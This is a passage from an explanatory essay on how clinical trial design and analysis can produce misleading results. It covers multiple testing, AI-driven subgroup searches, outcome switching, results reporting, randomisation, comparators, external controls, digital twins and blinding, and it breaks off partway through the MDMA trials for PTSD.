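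All of this requires more patients or reduces the trial's power. For 90% power to detect an effect on clear skin, the rash trial needs 217 patients per group at the usual significance limit and about 280 at a limit of 0.0083. The sponsor therefore has good reason to test only a few things.

Looking at the data early is another form of multiple testing. If a sponsor tests at 2.5% halfway through and again at the end, a useless drug passes at least once about 4.2% of the time. The O'Brien–Fleming method, a common remedy, allows very little of the false-positive risk at the early analysis. With one interim analysis at the halfway point, the p-value must be below about 0.0026 to stop the trial then, or below about 0.024 at the end. For example, a trial of a pill for a skin rash might have 220 patients per group, with 110 per group at the interim analysis. If 33 on placebo had clear skin at that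 point, the pill would need 47 clear patients to pass the ordinary 2.5% limit, but 54 to stop the trial. An effect large enough to stop the trial early is usually an overestimate, for the same reason that top-scoring compounds tend to do worse when retested.

A data monitoring committee of outside experts usually reviews the interim results, with help from a statistician who knows which treatment each patient received, and tells the sponsor only whether to continue. The committee may also recommend stopping for futility, when the drug has little chance of succeeding, and this doesn't increase the chance that an ineffective drug passes.

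### When a model searches a finished trial

The Bonferroni correction depends on the number of tests, which becomes very large when a machine-learning model searches trial data for responders. Drug Discovery News' *When a failed trial isn’t a failed drug* describes a commercial tool, NetraAI, that looks for combinations of traits separating patients who responded from those who didn't. Its makers limit each subgroup to between one and four variables so that a sponsor could recruit such patients. Even with this sensible limit, 30 yes-or-no traits produce about 470,000 possible subgroups. If the drug is useless and every subgroup is large enough to test, about 11,800 of them will pass the 2.5% threshold on average.

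Testing the model on patients held back from the same trial helps less than one might expect. The University of Cologne, which took part in the work, reports that a study in *Science* tested models that predict how people with schizophrenia respond to antipsychotic drugs. The models predicted well within the trial used to develop them, but no better than chance in other trials. Pooling data from several trials did not help.

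One well-documented attempt to rescue a failed drug this way involved lanabecestat. AstraZeneca and Eli Lilly hoped it would slow Alzheimer's disease by blocking BACE1, an enzyme that helps make the protein amyloid. *Turning failure into success* reports that their AMARANTH trial enrolled about 2,200 people. The companies stopped the trial early for futility. The drug lowered amyloid but did not slow patients' mental decline.

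Vaghari, Mohankumar and colleagues (2025), in *AI-guided patient stratification improves outcomes and efficiency*, reanalysed data from 1,354 of the AMARANTH patients using a model that predicts how fast someone will decline. The model was trained on data from 256 people in a separate research study, using amyloid levels, a gene variant called APOE4 and the density of grey matter in part of the brain. It sorted the AMARANTH patients into slow and rapid progressors using measurements taken before treatment. Slow progressors on the 50 mg dose declined 46% less over two years than those on placebo (p = 0.016).

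This search was more careful than most. The model did not use the trial's outcomes to draw the groups, and a test of whether the drug's effect differed between the groups was significant at the 5% level. But the p-value of 0.016 is much weaker evidence once the other tests are counted. With two doses and two kinds of patient, Vaghari and colleagues made four comparisons on the same scale, and the other three gave p-values of 0.60, 0.68 and 0.80. A Bonferroni correction would lower the significance threshold to 0.05 ÷ 4, or 0.0125, and 0.016 is above that.

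The choice of scale is a bigger problem. The 46% comes from the CDR-SOB, a clinician's rating of memory and daily functioning that the paper's methods section lists as a secondary outcome. On the listed primary outcome, a test of memory and thinking called the ADAS-Cog13, the same comparison gave a p-value of 0.37. The introduction still reports significant effects on "primary trial outcomes". *Turning failure into success* calls both scales primary. Because the trial stopped early, few patients had reached two years, and the reported effect size implies about 46 slow progressors in each of the two groups. Four of the seven authors worked for AstraZeneca.

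Evidence from verubecestat, which blocks BACE1 as lanabecestat does, suggests the opposite. Egan and colleagues reported in 2019 that people with early Alzheimer's who had not yet developed dementia did worse on the higher dose of verubecestat than on placebo. A benefit in the lanabecestat subgroup is a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence for it is weak.

To confirm the result, a sponsor would have to freeze the model and its cut-off, register one dose, one scale and one assessment date, and run a new randomised trial against placebo in people whom the model classes as slow progressors. Vaghari and colleagues calculate that 82 patients per group would give 90% power. That assumes the true effect is as large as the observed one, but the best of several results usually overestimates the effect. If the true effect is half as large, 82 per group gives only about 37% power, and reaching 90%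 takes about 325. A cheaper first step would be to register the hypothesis and apply the frozen model once to DAYBREAK-ALZ, the drug's other large trial. That trial enrolled people with mild dementia, so it may contain few slow progressors, and a good result there would justify a new trial but could not replace it.

Alto Neuroscience, which uses AI and brain measurements to match patients with psychiatric drugs, has run such a confirming trial for a different drug, ALTO-100. *A phase 2, double-blind, placebo-controlled study of NSI-189 phosphate* (Papakostas, Johe and colleagues, 2019) reported that the drug, then called NSI-189, missed its primary endpoint in 220 people with depression. Alto later gave it to patients in a phase 2a study with no placebo group, and those with poor cognition improved more than the rest, according to *Alto Neuroscience’s Depression Trial Failure Sends Shares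 Into Downward Spiral* (MedCity News). The company's 2024 poster, *Identification and Prospective Replication of a Cognitive Biomarker*, presented the finding as already replicated.

For the next trial, Alto Neuroscience used a memory test to select 301 patients, then randomised them to drug or placebo. ALTO-100 did no better than placebo, and the company said the phase 2a result had not been replicated. A likely explanation is that people with poor memory improved more in phase 2a for reasons unrelated to the drug, which a study without a placebo group can't detect. A memory score can be found without AI, but a subgroup chosen by a model could fail in the same way.

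### Evidence that advance commitment matters

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, collected 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two (8%) of the 25 published later. Only the later trials had registered their primary outcomes. About half of them found a benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, which researchers could have reported as the main finding if the trial had not been registered.

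Registration probably explains some of the fall from 57% to 8%, but a before-and-after comparison of 55 trials can't show how much. Kaplan and Irvin checked two other explanations and found that placebo comparisons were about as common in both periods and that industry co-funding made no difference. But ordinary care for heart patients improved enormously over those decades, which left less room for a new drug to help, and researchers may have found the treatments with the biggest effects first. Several later trials also tested supplements and hormones that had looked good only in observational studies.

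Turner and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, had a better basis for comparison because the FDA keeps its own record of the trials that sponsors submit. They compared the FDA's conclusions on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, with the journal articles.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive despite the verdict | Not published |
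|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

In the journals, 48 of 51 trials (94%) appeared positive, while the FDA judged only 51% of the trials it reviewed to be positive. The published articles also overstated the size of the drugs' effect by about a third. The FDA approved all 12 drugs, but it had seen the unfavourable trials, so selective publication misled doctors far more than the regulator. A model trained on the journal articles would have had the same bias as the doctors who read them. When Turner's group repeated the exercise in 2022 for four newer antidepressants, journals had accurately reported 7 of 15 unfavourable trials, up from 3 of 36 in the earlier study.

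Published trials may have changed their endpoints before publication. Chan and colleagues (2004), in *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials*, obtained the protocols of 102 Danish trials from ethics committees and found that 62% had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome. Mathieu and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, found that the registered and published outcomes differed in 46 of 147 properly registered trials. They could judge the effect of the difference in 23 of those, and in 19 it favoured a statistically significant result, which is hard to explain as carelessness.

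Registration did not end outcome switching. *COMPare* (Goldacre et al., 2019) checked 67 trials as they appeared in five leading medical journals and found that nine had reported their outcomes exactly as planned. The other 58 had left out planned outcomes, added new ones or both, without saying so. The team sent a correction letter about each of these, and the journals published 23 of the letters. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine*, one of the journals, objected that registry entries are often out of date and that the protocol is the better standard. That may excuse some of the discrepancies, but a reader who has only the registry entry can't tell which ones.

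FDA reviewers have the protocol and the patient-level data, so they are unlikely to miss a switched endpoint at the approval stage. Outsiders are easier to mislead in phase 2, when a company's press release may be all they have for months.

### Whether sponsors report their results

US law requires sponsors to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of collecting the last primary-endpoint measurement. According to Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026), the duty covers both positive and negative results, whether or not the drug wins approval. Since 2017 sponsors have also had to post the protocol and the statistical analysis plan with the results, which lets anyone compare the plan with what the sponsor did.

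Many sponsors have not complied. In an internal analysis, the FDA found no results for 29.6% of the trials that very probably fall under the rule. On 30 March 2026 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Wicks and Clissold (2026), in a law firm's commentary titled *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, attribute most lapses to missed deadlines, staff turnover and sponsors that no longer exist. They know the reporting process better than most, but they also represent the companies. Administrative lapses can also bias the record, because a company has more reason to complete the paperwork for a drug it still hopes to sell.

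The FDA has sent about ten formal noncompliance letters in five years, which is unlikely to worry the sponsors of 3,000 overdue trials. It can fine a violator up to $10,000 a day, according to RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*, which would come to $3.65 million a year. By Wicks and Clissold's count in April, the agency had sent 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021. In July 2026, the list of formal notices on the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page showed no fines, and none of the dated notices was from 2025. The FDA sent two more letters in October 2026, to Duchesnay and Addex Pharma, according to Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*.

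The FDA has more leverage when a company applies for approval. Sponsors of certain applications must certify that they have complied with the registry rules, as Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals heightened enforcement focus on ClinicalTrials.gov compliance* explains. The requirement doesn't apply to drugs that companies abandon, which are the ones with the worst results. AI-discovered drugs have their best record in phase 1, but phase 1 trials are exempt from the reporting rule, so that record depends heavily on what companies choose to announce.

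### Commitments that don't bind

A registered endpoint restrains a sponsor only if it is specific. Mathieu and colleagues found that only 147 of 323 published trials had a clearly stated primary outcome registered before the trial ended. If the entry for the rash trial gave the endpoint as "improvement in rash", the sponsor could choose among three rating scales, four visits, and either the average change or the share of patients who improved. All 24 combinations would match the entry. An endpoint such as "clear skin on the investigator's rating at week 16" would allow only one analysis.

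Sponsors can still change a precisely defined endpoint late in a trial. The registry records the date of an edit but does not prevent it, so readers have to compare the dates in the entry's history with the end of enrolment and the date of unblinding, which few do. A change made after unblinding should count as a new hypothesis, whatever reason the sponsor gives.

A sponsor can register a bad design and follow it exactly. It might compare its pill with too low a dose of a rival drug, or stop measuring before the benefit fades. The p-value would be correct for the question the sponsor registered, but doctors would learn little about whether to prescribe the pill.

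## Random assignment and the choice of comparison group

A sponsor can follow its registered plan exactly and still get the wrong answer if the two groups of patients differed before anyone took the drug. Random assignment prevents systematic differences between the groups at the start of the trial. It doesn't stop a sponsor from choosing a comparison treatment that is easy to outperform, and software that designs trials to succeed could make that more common.

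### What random assignment does

Suppose that 60 of the 200 patients in the rash trial will recover whatever they take, because of a gene that nobody has discovered. If doctors chose who got the pill, they might pick healthier-looking patients, who could include many of the 60. Random assignment by computer doesn't depend on health or genes, so on average it puts 30 of the 60 in each group. In about 95% of trials, the pill group gets between 24 and 36 of them.

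Random assignment balances the groups on average for every trait, including traits that nobody has measured. Some chance imbalance remains, which the p-value allows for. When doctors or patients choose the treatment instead, an analyst can correct only for the differences on record.

*Bias in Treatment Assignment in Controlled Clinical Trials* sorted 145 papers on heart-attack treatments by how patients were assigned to groups. Where the people enrolling patients could not see the random assignments, 14% of papers had a statistically significant imbalance in at least one factor that affects how patients fare. The share was 26.7% where those people might have seen the assignments and 58.1% where assignment wasn't random. Chance alone would produce about 14% if each paper compared three unrelated factors at the 5% level.

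### Hiding the next assignment

A random list protects a trial only if the people who enrol patients can't see or guess the next entry, a safeguard called allocation concealment. A recruiter who knows the next assignment may describe the trial differently to a patient, or not approach that patient at all. *Mechanisms and direction of allocation bias in randomised clinical trials* describes how concealment worked in the 1948 British trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis, which most historians regard as the first properly randomised trial. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill drew up the random list, and the details went into sealed envelopes that showed only the hospital's name and a number.

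Suppose half of the rash patients have a mild rash, which clears untreated in 40% of cases, and half have a severe one, which clears untreated in 20%. Doctors who can see the list hold back some severe cases when the pill is next and some mild cases when the placebo is next. If 70% of the pill group and 30% of the placebo group end up with mild rashes, the rash will clear in 34% of patients on a useless pill, compared with 26% on placebo. In a trial with 217 patients per group, the pill would pass the 2.5% test about 44% of the time.

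Concealment differs from blinding because it matters only until the patient has joined a group. A trial that compares surgery with tablets can't blind its patients, but it can conceal the list of upcoming assignments. Giving the drug to every second patient, or to those born on even dates, doesn't conceal the assignments because doctors can predict them. In modern trials, a central computer usually releases each assignment only after the doctor has enrolled the patient.

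*Empirical evidence of bias* (Schulz and colleagues, 1995) examined how inadequate concealment affected results in 250 trials from 33 reviews of care in pregnancy and childbirth. The odds of an outcome are the number of patients who have it divided by the number who don't, and the odds ratio is the odds in the treated group divided by the odds in the control group. Trials with inadequate concealment exaggerated the odds ratio by 41% compared with well-concealed ones, and trials that didn't describe their method clearly exaggerated it by 30%. An exaggeration of 41% would make a useless rash pill appear to clear the rash in 42% of patients, against 30% on placebo.

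Later studies found much less exaggeration. Page, Higgins and colleagues (2016), in *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, pooled seven studies and found an average exaggeration of 10% (95% interval 3% to 16%). Savović, Turner and colleagues (2017), in *Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews*, found 8% in a collection of 2,443 trials. With either figure, the useless rash pill would show a result of about 32% against 30%. In nutrition trials, *Empirical evidence of study design biases in nutrition randomised controlled trials* found no exaggeration on average.

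The later averages probably understate what happens when someone exploits an open list, because they group trials with poor concealment with trials that merely failed to describe it. In the collection that Savović and colleagues used, only 6% of trials had clearly poor concealment, while 52% were unclear, and many of those may have concealed assignment properly. Even a two-point bias raises the false-positive rate from 2.5% to about 7% in a trial with 217 patients per group.

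### Placebo, an existing drug, or "no worse than"

A placebo comparison shows whether a drug has any effect, but doctors also need to know whether it works better than existing ones. When an effective treatment exists for a serious disease, sponsors usually can't ethically withhold it. They can give everyone the standard treatment plus either the new drug or a placebo, or compare the new drug directly with the existing one.

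Testing a new drug against an existing one usually takes more patients than testing it against a placebo. If an existing pill clears the rash in 38% of patients and the new one in 45%, a trial needs about 1,040 patients per group for 90% power, compared with 217 if the new pill is tested against a placebo with a 30% clearance rate. Takeda's pivotal trials of zasocitinib included both a placebo group and a group on apremilast, an older psoriasis pill. Apremilast is a reasonable comparison for people who want a pill, but several injected drugs clear psoriasis more often, so beating it doesn't make zasocitinib the best treatment available.

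Some sponsors try to show only that a new drug is not much worse than an old one, perhaps because the new drug is safer or easier to take. In this design, called a non-inferiority trial, the sponsor sets a margin, the largest loss of benefit it would accept. Suppose the old rash pill cleared the rash in 50% of patients in earlier trials, against 30% on placebo. With a margin of 10 points, the new pill has to keep at least half of that 20-point benefit. In a trial with 500 patients per group, the new pill clears the rash in 48% of patients and the old one in 50%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 8 points worse to 4 points better. The trial succeeds because a loss of 8 points is within the margin.

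If the trial happened to enrol patients with a stubborn rash that neither pill affects, about 30% would recover in each group, and a useless new pill would pass about 93% of the time. The FDA notes in its June 2026 draft guidance that a finding of non-inferiority can mean that both drugs worked or that neither did. It considers the design credible when the old drug has shown a large and consistent effect in earlier trials with similar patients and settings. Careless work, such as missed doses and wrong diagnoses, shrinks the difference between groups, which helps a sponsor that wants to show its drug is similar but hurts one that wants to show its drug is better. Adding a small placebo group, where that is ethical, would show whether the old drug was working in this trial.

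### Patients from outside the trial

A sponsor can also give the drug to everyone in its trial and compare them with patients who were never in it, such as people in an earlier trial, a disease registry or hospital records. The FDA's draft sets out six conditions under which such an external control can support effectiveness:

1. Doctors know well how the disease progresses without the drug.
2. The outside patients closely resemble the treated ones.
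3. Both groups received very similar other treatments.
4. The endpoint is objective and meaningful, and researchers defined and measured it comparably in both groups.
5. The observation period starts at a comparable point for both groups.
6. The estimated effect, from an analysis the sponsor fixed in advance, is so large that bias is unlikely to explain all of it.

Some cancers meet the first condition because their tumours rarely shrink without treatment. The rash fails it because many patients recover without treatment. The fifth condition is easy to overlook. The FDA's *Considerations for the Design and Conduct of Externally Controlled Trials* (2023), also a draft, gives the example of genetic disorders that doctors once diagnosed from symptoms and now often detect earlier with a genetic test. If symptoms appear at 60, a test finds the disease at 55, and patients die at 64 either way,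 survival after diagnosis rises from four years to nine without any drug.

The 2023 draft tells sponsors to choose the external control before the trial starts and to document every data source they considered, because a sponsor that compares several registries can pick the one where patients did worst. It also warns that in many situations an external control is unlikely to give credible proof, and sponsors should then choose another design "regardless of the prevalence of disease". It advises against non-inferiority claims with external controls.

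Researchers rarely meet this standard. *Design, Conduct, and Analysis of Externally Controlled Trials* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) examined 180 such trials published between 2010 and 2023. Only 29 (16%) had planned the external control in the protocol, and 60 (33%) used statistical methods to make the outside patients comparable to the treated ones. When the treated and external patients' data came from different periods, the typical gap was five years.

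Errors from using historical controls tend to favour the new treatment. In *Randomized versus Historical Controls for Clinical Trials* (1982), Sacks, Chalmers and Smith compared studies of six treatments that had been tested with both historical and randomised controls. The new treatment came out ahead in 79% of 56 studies with historical controls and in 20% of 50 randomised trials. The treated patients did about equally well in both kinds of study, so most of the difference came from the historical control patients, who did worse than the randomised ones. This is to be expected, because general care improves over time and trials tend to enrol healthier people.

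*Quantitative bias analysis for single-arm trials with external control arms* tested more modern methods by replacing the control groups in 15 comparisons from lung-cancer trials with patients from observational data. It compared hazard ratios, where 0.8 means a death rate 20% lower than in the control group. A natural reading of its average figures suggests that a useless drug would have seemed to cut the death rate by about 22%. Adjusting for measured differences between the groups reduced this false benefit to about 13%, and a further correction for unmeasured and badly measured factors reduced it to about 9%, which could still be mistaken for a modest real effect.

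External controls sometimes match trial patients well. *Constructing an External Control Arm Using the French REALYSA Cohort* compared 410 lymphoma patients in a randomised trial with 191 given the same treatment in routine care, after weighting the groups to resemble each other. The hazard ratio for the cancer worsening or death was 0.98, close to the 1.0 that a perfect match would give. But its interval ran from 0.59 to 1.62, so the comparison could have missed a large mismatch.

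In rare diseases the FDA has been less consistent than its drafts suggest. BioSpace's *FDA reversals in rare disease space highlight confusion around external controls* reports that in December the agency let Praxis change its pivotal trial of the epilepsy drug elsunersen from a blinded trial with a sham procedure to one that compares patients with their own earlier condition. FDA guidance also encourages developers of cell and gene therapies to consider external controls.

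### Tilting a randomised trial

Random assignment makes the comparison fair between the two treatments the sponsor chose, in the patients it chose. The sponsor can use either choice to favor its drug while keeping the false-positive rate at 2.5%.

Trials of psychotherapy for depression give a rough idea of how much a weak comparator can matter. According to *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression*, 16% of control patients on a waiting list responded, compared with 19% of those receiving usual care. Patients who got the therapy improved by similar amounts in both kinds of trial. A therapist running a trial can therefore get a larger effect by putting the control group on a waiting list. In drug trials, the equivalents are a low dose of the rival drug or a rival that doctors no longer use.

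In a run-in period, every patient takes a placebo or the drug before random assignment. *Study design challenges and strategies in clinical trials for rare diseases* explains that this can reduce the placebo response and steady the starting measurements, which raises power. A run-in on the drug also removes people who can't tolerate it. Suppose 1,000 patients start, 200 quit because of nausea, and the sponsor randomises the other 800. If 5% of the drug group then quits because of nausea, the sponsor can report 5%, although about 24% of the people who tried the drug couldn't stay on it. In PARADIGM-HF, a 2014 trial of the heart-failure drug sacubitril–valsartan, more than 10,000 patients entered a run-in on the two drugs under comparison, and about a fifth left before random assignment. The result was sound for patients who could take both drugs, but doctors had to judge how far it applied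 to everyone else.

Narrow eligibility also makes a drug look safer and its benefit clearer, because it excludes patients who are more likely to have complications, such as those who are older, have kidney disease or take other medicines. *Real-World Emulation of Landmark Lung Cancer Trials* notes that trials of immune therapies for lung cancer used strict entry criteria, while patients in ordinary clinics have more additional illnesses, so it remains unclear whether they benefit as much. Under the FDA's 2026 draft, entry criteria should reflect the people who will use the drug, with exclusions only for scientific reasons, and the control group should receive current standard care.

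### When software designs the trial

Sponsors have long simulated trials to choose a sample size. *Digital Twins for Clinical Development* (Yang, 2026) describes a more ambitious version, in which a model trained on data from earlier patients generates simulated patients and their outcomes. The sponsor runs the planned trial on these simulated patients many times to compare entry criteria, sample sizes and dates for measuring the endpoint. This could keep real patients from joining trials that were unlikely to give an answer.

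Software that designs a trial only to maximise the predicted chance of success can bias the result. With 217 patients per group, the rash pill has a 90% chance of beating a placebo and about a 32% chance of beating the existing pill that clears 38%, so the software will choose the placebo. It will also exclude older patients if they respond less, and measure the rash in whichever week the gap is widest. This can happen without anyone at the company intending to bias the trial. The simplest safeguard is for people to set the comparator, the patients and the endpoint first, and to let the software optimise only things such as the number of patients and visits.

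The predicted chance of success will also be too high, because the winner's curse applies to trial designs as well as molecules. If 1,000 designs all have a true 70% chance of success and the simulation's errors are typically 5 points, the best-looking design will appear to have about an 86% chance. Yang, who works for the drug maker AbbVie, adds that errors in the simulated patients and errors in their simulated outcomes compound.

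### Digital twins as an adjustment

Drug developers use "digital twin" for several things. The most useful is a prediction of how a particular patient would do in the control group. The sponsor trains a model on control patients from earlier trials and then locks it. When a new patient joins, the model takes measurements from before treatment, such as age, test scores and scans, and produces one number. The patient still gets the drug or the placebo at random, and researchers still measure the real outcome. The analysis then uses an equation like this:

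Outcome = starting level + drug effect × (1 if on the drug, 0 if not) + weight × prediction + error

If the model predicted that a patient would lose 10 points on a memory test and the patient lost 11, the prediction error is one point. Comparing prediction errors across groups involves less random variation than comparing raw scores. For a continuous outcome, this multiplies the variance of the estimated effect by about 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between prediction and outcome. The number of patients needed falls in the same proportion.

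| Correlation (ρ) | Reduction in patients | Patients needed instead of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 364 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 300 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 204 |

Actual savings have been closer to the figures at the top of the table. Yang cites a reanalysis of the AWARE trial in Alzheimer's disease, where the adjustment cut unexplained variance by about 9% to 15%. *Enhancing Longitudinal Clinical Trial Efficiency with Digital Twins* (2024) estimated savings of 7.1% and 13.0% in another Alzheimer's trial, which would correspond to correlations of about 0.27 and 0.36. *A Weighted Prognostic Covariate Adjustment Method* (2023) cites a case study with a 20% smaller control group. Part of this gain is available without AI, because adjusting for ordinary measurements such as the starting test score also removes variation.

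A bad model doesn't make a useless drug look good, because the model uses only data from before treatment and random assignment spreads its errors evenly across the groups. If its predictions are worthless, the equation gives them a weight near zero. The risk to the sponsor is that the trial will have less power than planned. Suppose a trial would need 400 patients for 90% power, but the sponsor enrols only 300 because it expects a correlation of 0.5 between predictions and outcomes. If the true correlation is 0.3, power drops to about 84%, and if it is zero, to about 80%. The false-positive rate stays at 2.5% in each case.

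Smith, Fakhouri and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Considerations for Using Artificial Intelligence Models to Reduce Sample Sizes*, recommend checking the correlation partway through the trial, which researchers can do without knowing who got the drug, and enrolling more patients if it is too low. They call the consequences of a wrong decision low because the sponsor bears the risk. This somewhat understates the consequences, since patients also lose when a trial misses a drug that works. Most of the group work for Unlearn.AI, which sells these models, but they are open about the method's limits and urge extra care in very small trials, with outcomes that aren't on a continuous scale, and where the predicted trait also changes how well the drug works.

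### Digital twins in place of the control group

A sponsor could instead give the drug to everyone and use a model's predictions as the control group. Suppose patients in the model's training data lost 12 points a year on a functioning scale, but care has since improved and similar patients now lose 9. The model would still predict a loss of 12, so a useless drug would appear to slow the decline by 3 points a year.

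Suppose a drug is useless, and an outdated model predicts that patients will lose 12 points when they actually lose 9. In a randomised trial, both groups lose 9 points, so the estimated benefit is zero, and the sponsor can see from the placebo group that the model is out of date. Without a placebo group, the drug appears to save 3 points. If individual outcomes vary around the predictions by about 7 points, the drug will pass a test at the 2.5% significance level about 99% of the time in a 100-patient trial with no placebo group.

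Yang gives the general rule that the bias equals the average gap between the model's predictions and how these patients would have fared without the drug. Nobody can calculate that gap from the trial's data, because every patient received the drug. A model can predict accurately for past patients it has never seen and still fail here, since those patients also received the old care. Some sponsors propose a compromise, supplementing a small real control group with predictions. If half of the control group were real patients and half were predictions, with equal weight, the false benefit in this example would fall to 1.5 points.

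Regulators have treated the two uses differently. Yang reports that in 2022 the European Medicines Agency, the European Union's drug regulator, issued a favourable opinion on the adjustment method in phase 2 and phase 3 trials with continuous outcomes. The FDA's 2023 guidance on adjusting for patients' starting characteristics is consistent with it. Yang's list of regulatory milestones includes no endorsement of predictions as a replacement for the control group, and the FDA's later documents on AI don't endorse any particular use of digital twins. A control group made of predictions is in effect an external control whose data have passed through a model, so a sponsor should expect at least the same six conditions to apply.

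### Choosing patients with a model

A sponsor can also use a model to choose who enters the trial, and the comparison stays sound as long as the sponsor fixes the selection rule before enrolment.

Suppose a model picks out the 30% of rash patients most likely to respond. The rash clears in 60% of them on the pill and 30% on placebo, while among the other patients it clears in 33% on the pill and 30% on placebo. A trial of the selected patients needs only about 56 per group for 90% power, compared with about 389 per group for a trial of everyone. The company saves most of the cost, and fewer people take a drug that does little for them. But the 30-point benefit applies only to the selected patients. If doctors then prescribe the pill to everyone with the rash, the average benefit is about 11 points.

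When a model selects the patients for a trial, doctors can prescribe the drug to the right patients only if they can run the same model on the same measurements, which may involve a scan or blood test that few clinics offer. A sponsor can learn more by also enrolling some patients the model rejects, randomising them separately, and stating beforehand that it will test the selected group first. If the rejected patients benefit just as much, doctors don't need the model to choose who gets the drug. If they don't benefit, the FDA has a reason to limit the label to patients the model selects.

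## Blinding, dropouts and falsified data

Random assignment creates two comparable groups at the start of a trial. After that, people may learn or guess who is getting the drug, some patients will drop out, and someone may record measurements that were never taken. Any of these can make the groups' results differ for reasons unrelated to the drug.

### Whom blinding covers

Blinding can cover four kinds of people, including patients. Patients who know they are on a new rash pill may expect to improve and rate their itching lower, while those who know they are on placebo may buy a steroid cream or quit the trial. According to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, when patients aren't blinded, those in the control group drop out significantly more often than those on the new treatment, but well-designed blinded trials seldom have this problem.

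Clinicians who know the assignments may see the pill patients more often or prescribe other medicines to the placebo patients, so blinding them helps to keep care equal. Blinding the assessor, who rates the outcome, prevents them from rating nearly clear skin more leniently in patients on the pill. An analyst who knows the assignments could favour the drug when settling doubtful cases, such as whether to exclude a patient who missed a third of the doses.

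"Double-blind" usually means that neither the patients nor their clinicians know which treatment each patient is getting, but researchers use the term loosely, so a good trial report lists everyone who was kept unaware. Blinding the assessor does not make up for unblinded patients when the outcome is a symptom they report, such as itching, because knowing what they are taking may affect their answers.

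### How much blinding matters

Researchers have measured the effect of blinding in two ways and got different answers. One is to compare blinded trials with unblinded trials of similar treatments. Page and colleagues pooled four such studies of blinding outcome assessors. They divided the odds ratio in trials with unblinded assessors by the odds ratio in trials with blinded assessors, so 1 means no difference and a lower figure means the unblinded trials made the treatment look better. The average was 1.01, with a 95% interval from 0.90 to 1.13.

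The other way is to have a blinded and an unblinded assessor judge the same patients. Page and colleagues report a ratio of 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96) from such trials for yes-or-no outcomes that involve judgement. Unblinded assessors also exaggerated effects by 0.23 standard deviations on rating scales and by 27% for the time until an event. A ratio of 0.64 would make a useless rash pill appear to clear the skin of 40% of patients, against 30% on placebo. With 217 patients per group, the pill would pass the 2.5% test about 60% of the time.

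The largest study of the first kind is MetaBLIND, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (2020). It covered 1,153 trials from 142 meta-analyses, which pool the results of several trials. The ratio was 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) for assessors making subjective judgements and 0.91 (0.61 to 1.34) for patients reporting their own outcomes. The researchers concluded that blinding might matter less than people think, or that their method might have missed a real effect, and they recommended that trials keep blinding in the meantime.

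Both sets of findings can be right, because unblinded trials differ from blinded ones in other ways. For example, patients in unblinded trials might take the pill less reliably, so that it clears the rash in 40% of them instead of 45%, while lenient assessors add five points. Both kinds of trial would then report 45%, and comparing them would show no bias. Bias can also favor either drug, since a doctor who trusts the old drug may rate the new one too low, and opposite biases cancel out when trials are averaged. Some trials counted as blinded may also not have been blinded in practice.

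Having two people assess the same patient removes the differences between trials, so it is better evidence that leniency happens. But few trials do this, and those that do may be the ones where someone already feared bias. MetaBLIND's interval for patient-reported outcomes is also wide enough to include a large exaggeration. In *The impact of blinding on trial results*, Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) describe the whole body of evidence as inconsistent. Dental trials, though, fit the older view. In the 224 pooled in *Influence of blinding on treatment effect size estimate in randomized controlled trials*, effects were 0.19 standard deviations larger where patients and assessors were not both blinded.

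Knowing which treatment a patient received can also make a drug look safer, since a doctor who likes a new drug may be less likely to blame it for a headache. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* reports that odds ratios for harm were about a third lower in trials with unblinded patients.

It is reasonable to worry about blinding in proportion to how much the endpoint depends on judgement or effort. Knowing which treatment a patient received can't bias a doctor's assessment of whether the patient has died, but it might change the care the patient got beforehand.

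### When patients can feel the drug

A trial that starts out perfectly blinded can lose its blinding if the drug causes a dry mouth, a flush or a change in mood, a problem called functional unblinding. The FDA's June 2026 draft guidance gives an example of a randomised, double-blind, placebo-controlled trial that might still fail the legal requirement to be adequate and well-controlled. In this example, the drug's effects commonly reveal who is taking it, and the benefit appears on an endpoint where knowing the treatment can bias the result, such as the six-minute walk test.

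In that test, patients walk up and down a corridor as far as they can in six minutes. The distance is measured objectively, but it depends on how hard they try and how warmly the staff encourage them. Suppose a useless drug causes flushing in everyone who takes it, and the patients notice this and push themselves to walk 20 metres farther. If distances vary by about 80 metres between patients, a trial with 250 per group will show a statistically significant benefit about 80% of the time, even if the person measuring the distance is blinded.

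Side effects can unblind a trial by revealing who received the drug. Sponsors have less warning of this when a drug acts on a new target, as some AI-discovered drugs do, because nobody knows its side effects in advance. Unblinding could affect the results for rentosertib, whose trials measure breathing with a test that depends partly on the patient's effort.

### The MDMA application

The best-documented dispute over functional unblinding concerns MDMA (ecstasy), which Lykos Therapeutics wanted to sell, together with psychotherapy, for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). In two phase 3 trials, MAPP1 and MAPP2, patients had three day-long sessions on MDMA or placebo, and both groups received the same therapy. The primary endpoint was the CAPS-5, an interview-based score of PTSD severity. In MAPP1 the score fell by 24.5 points on MDMA and 12.6 on placebo, and in MAPP2 it fell by 23.7 and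 14.8. Both differences were statistically significant.

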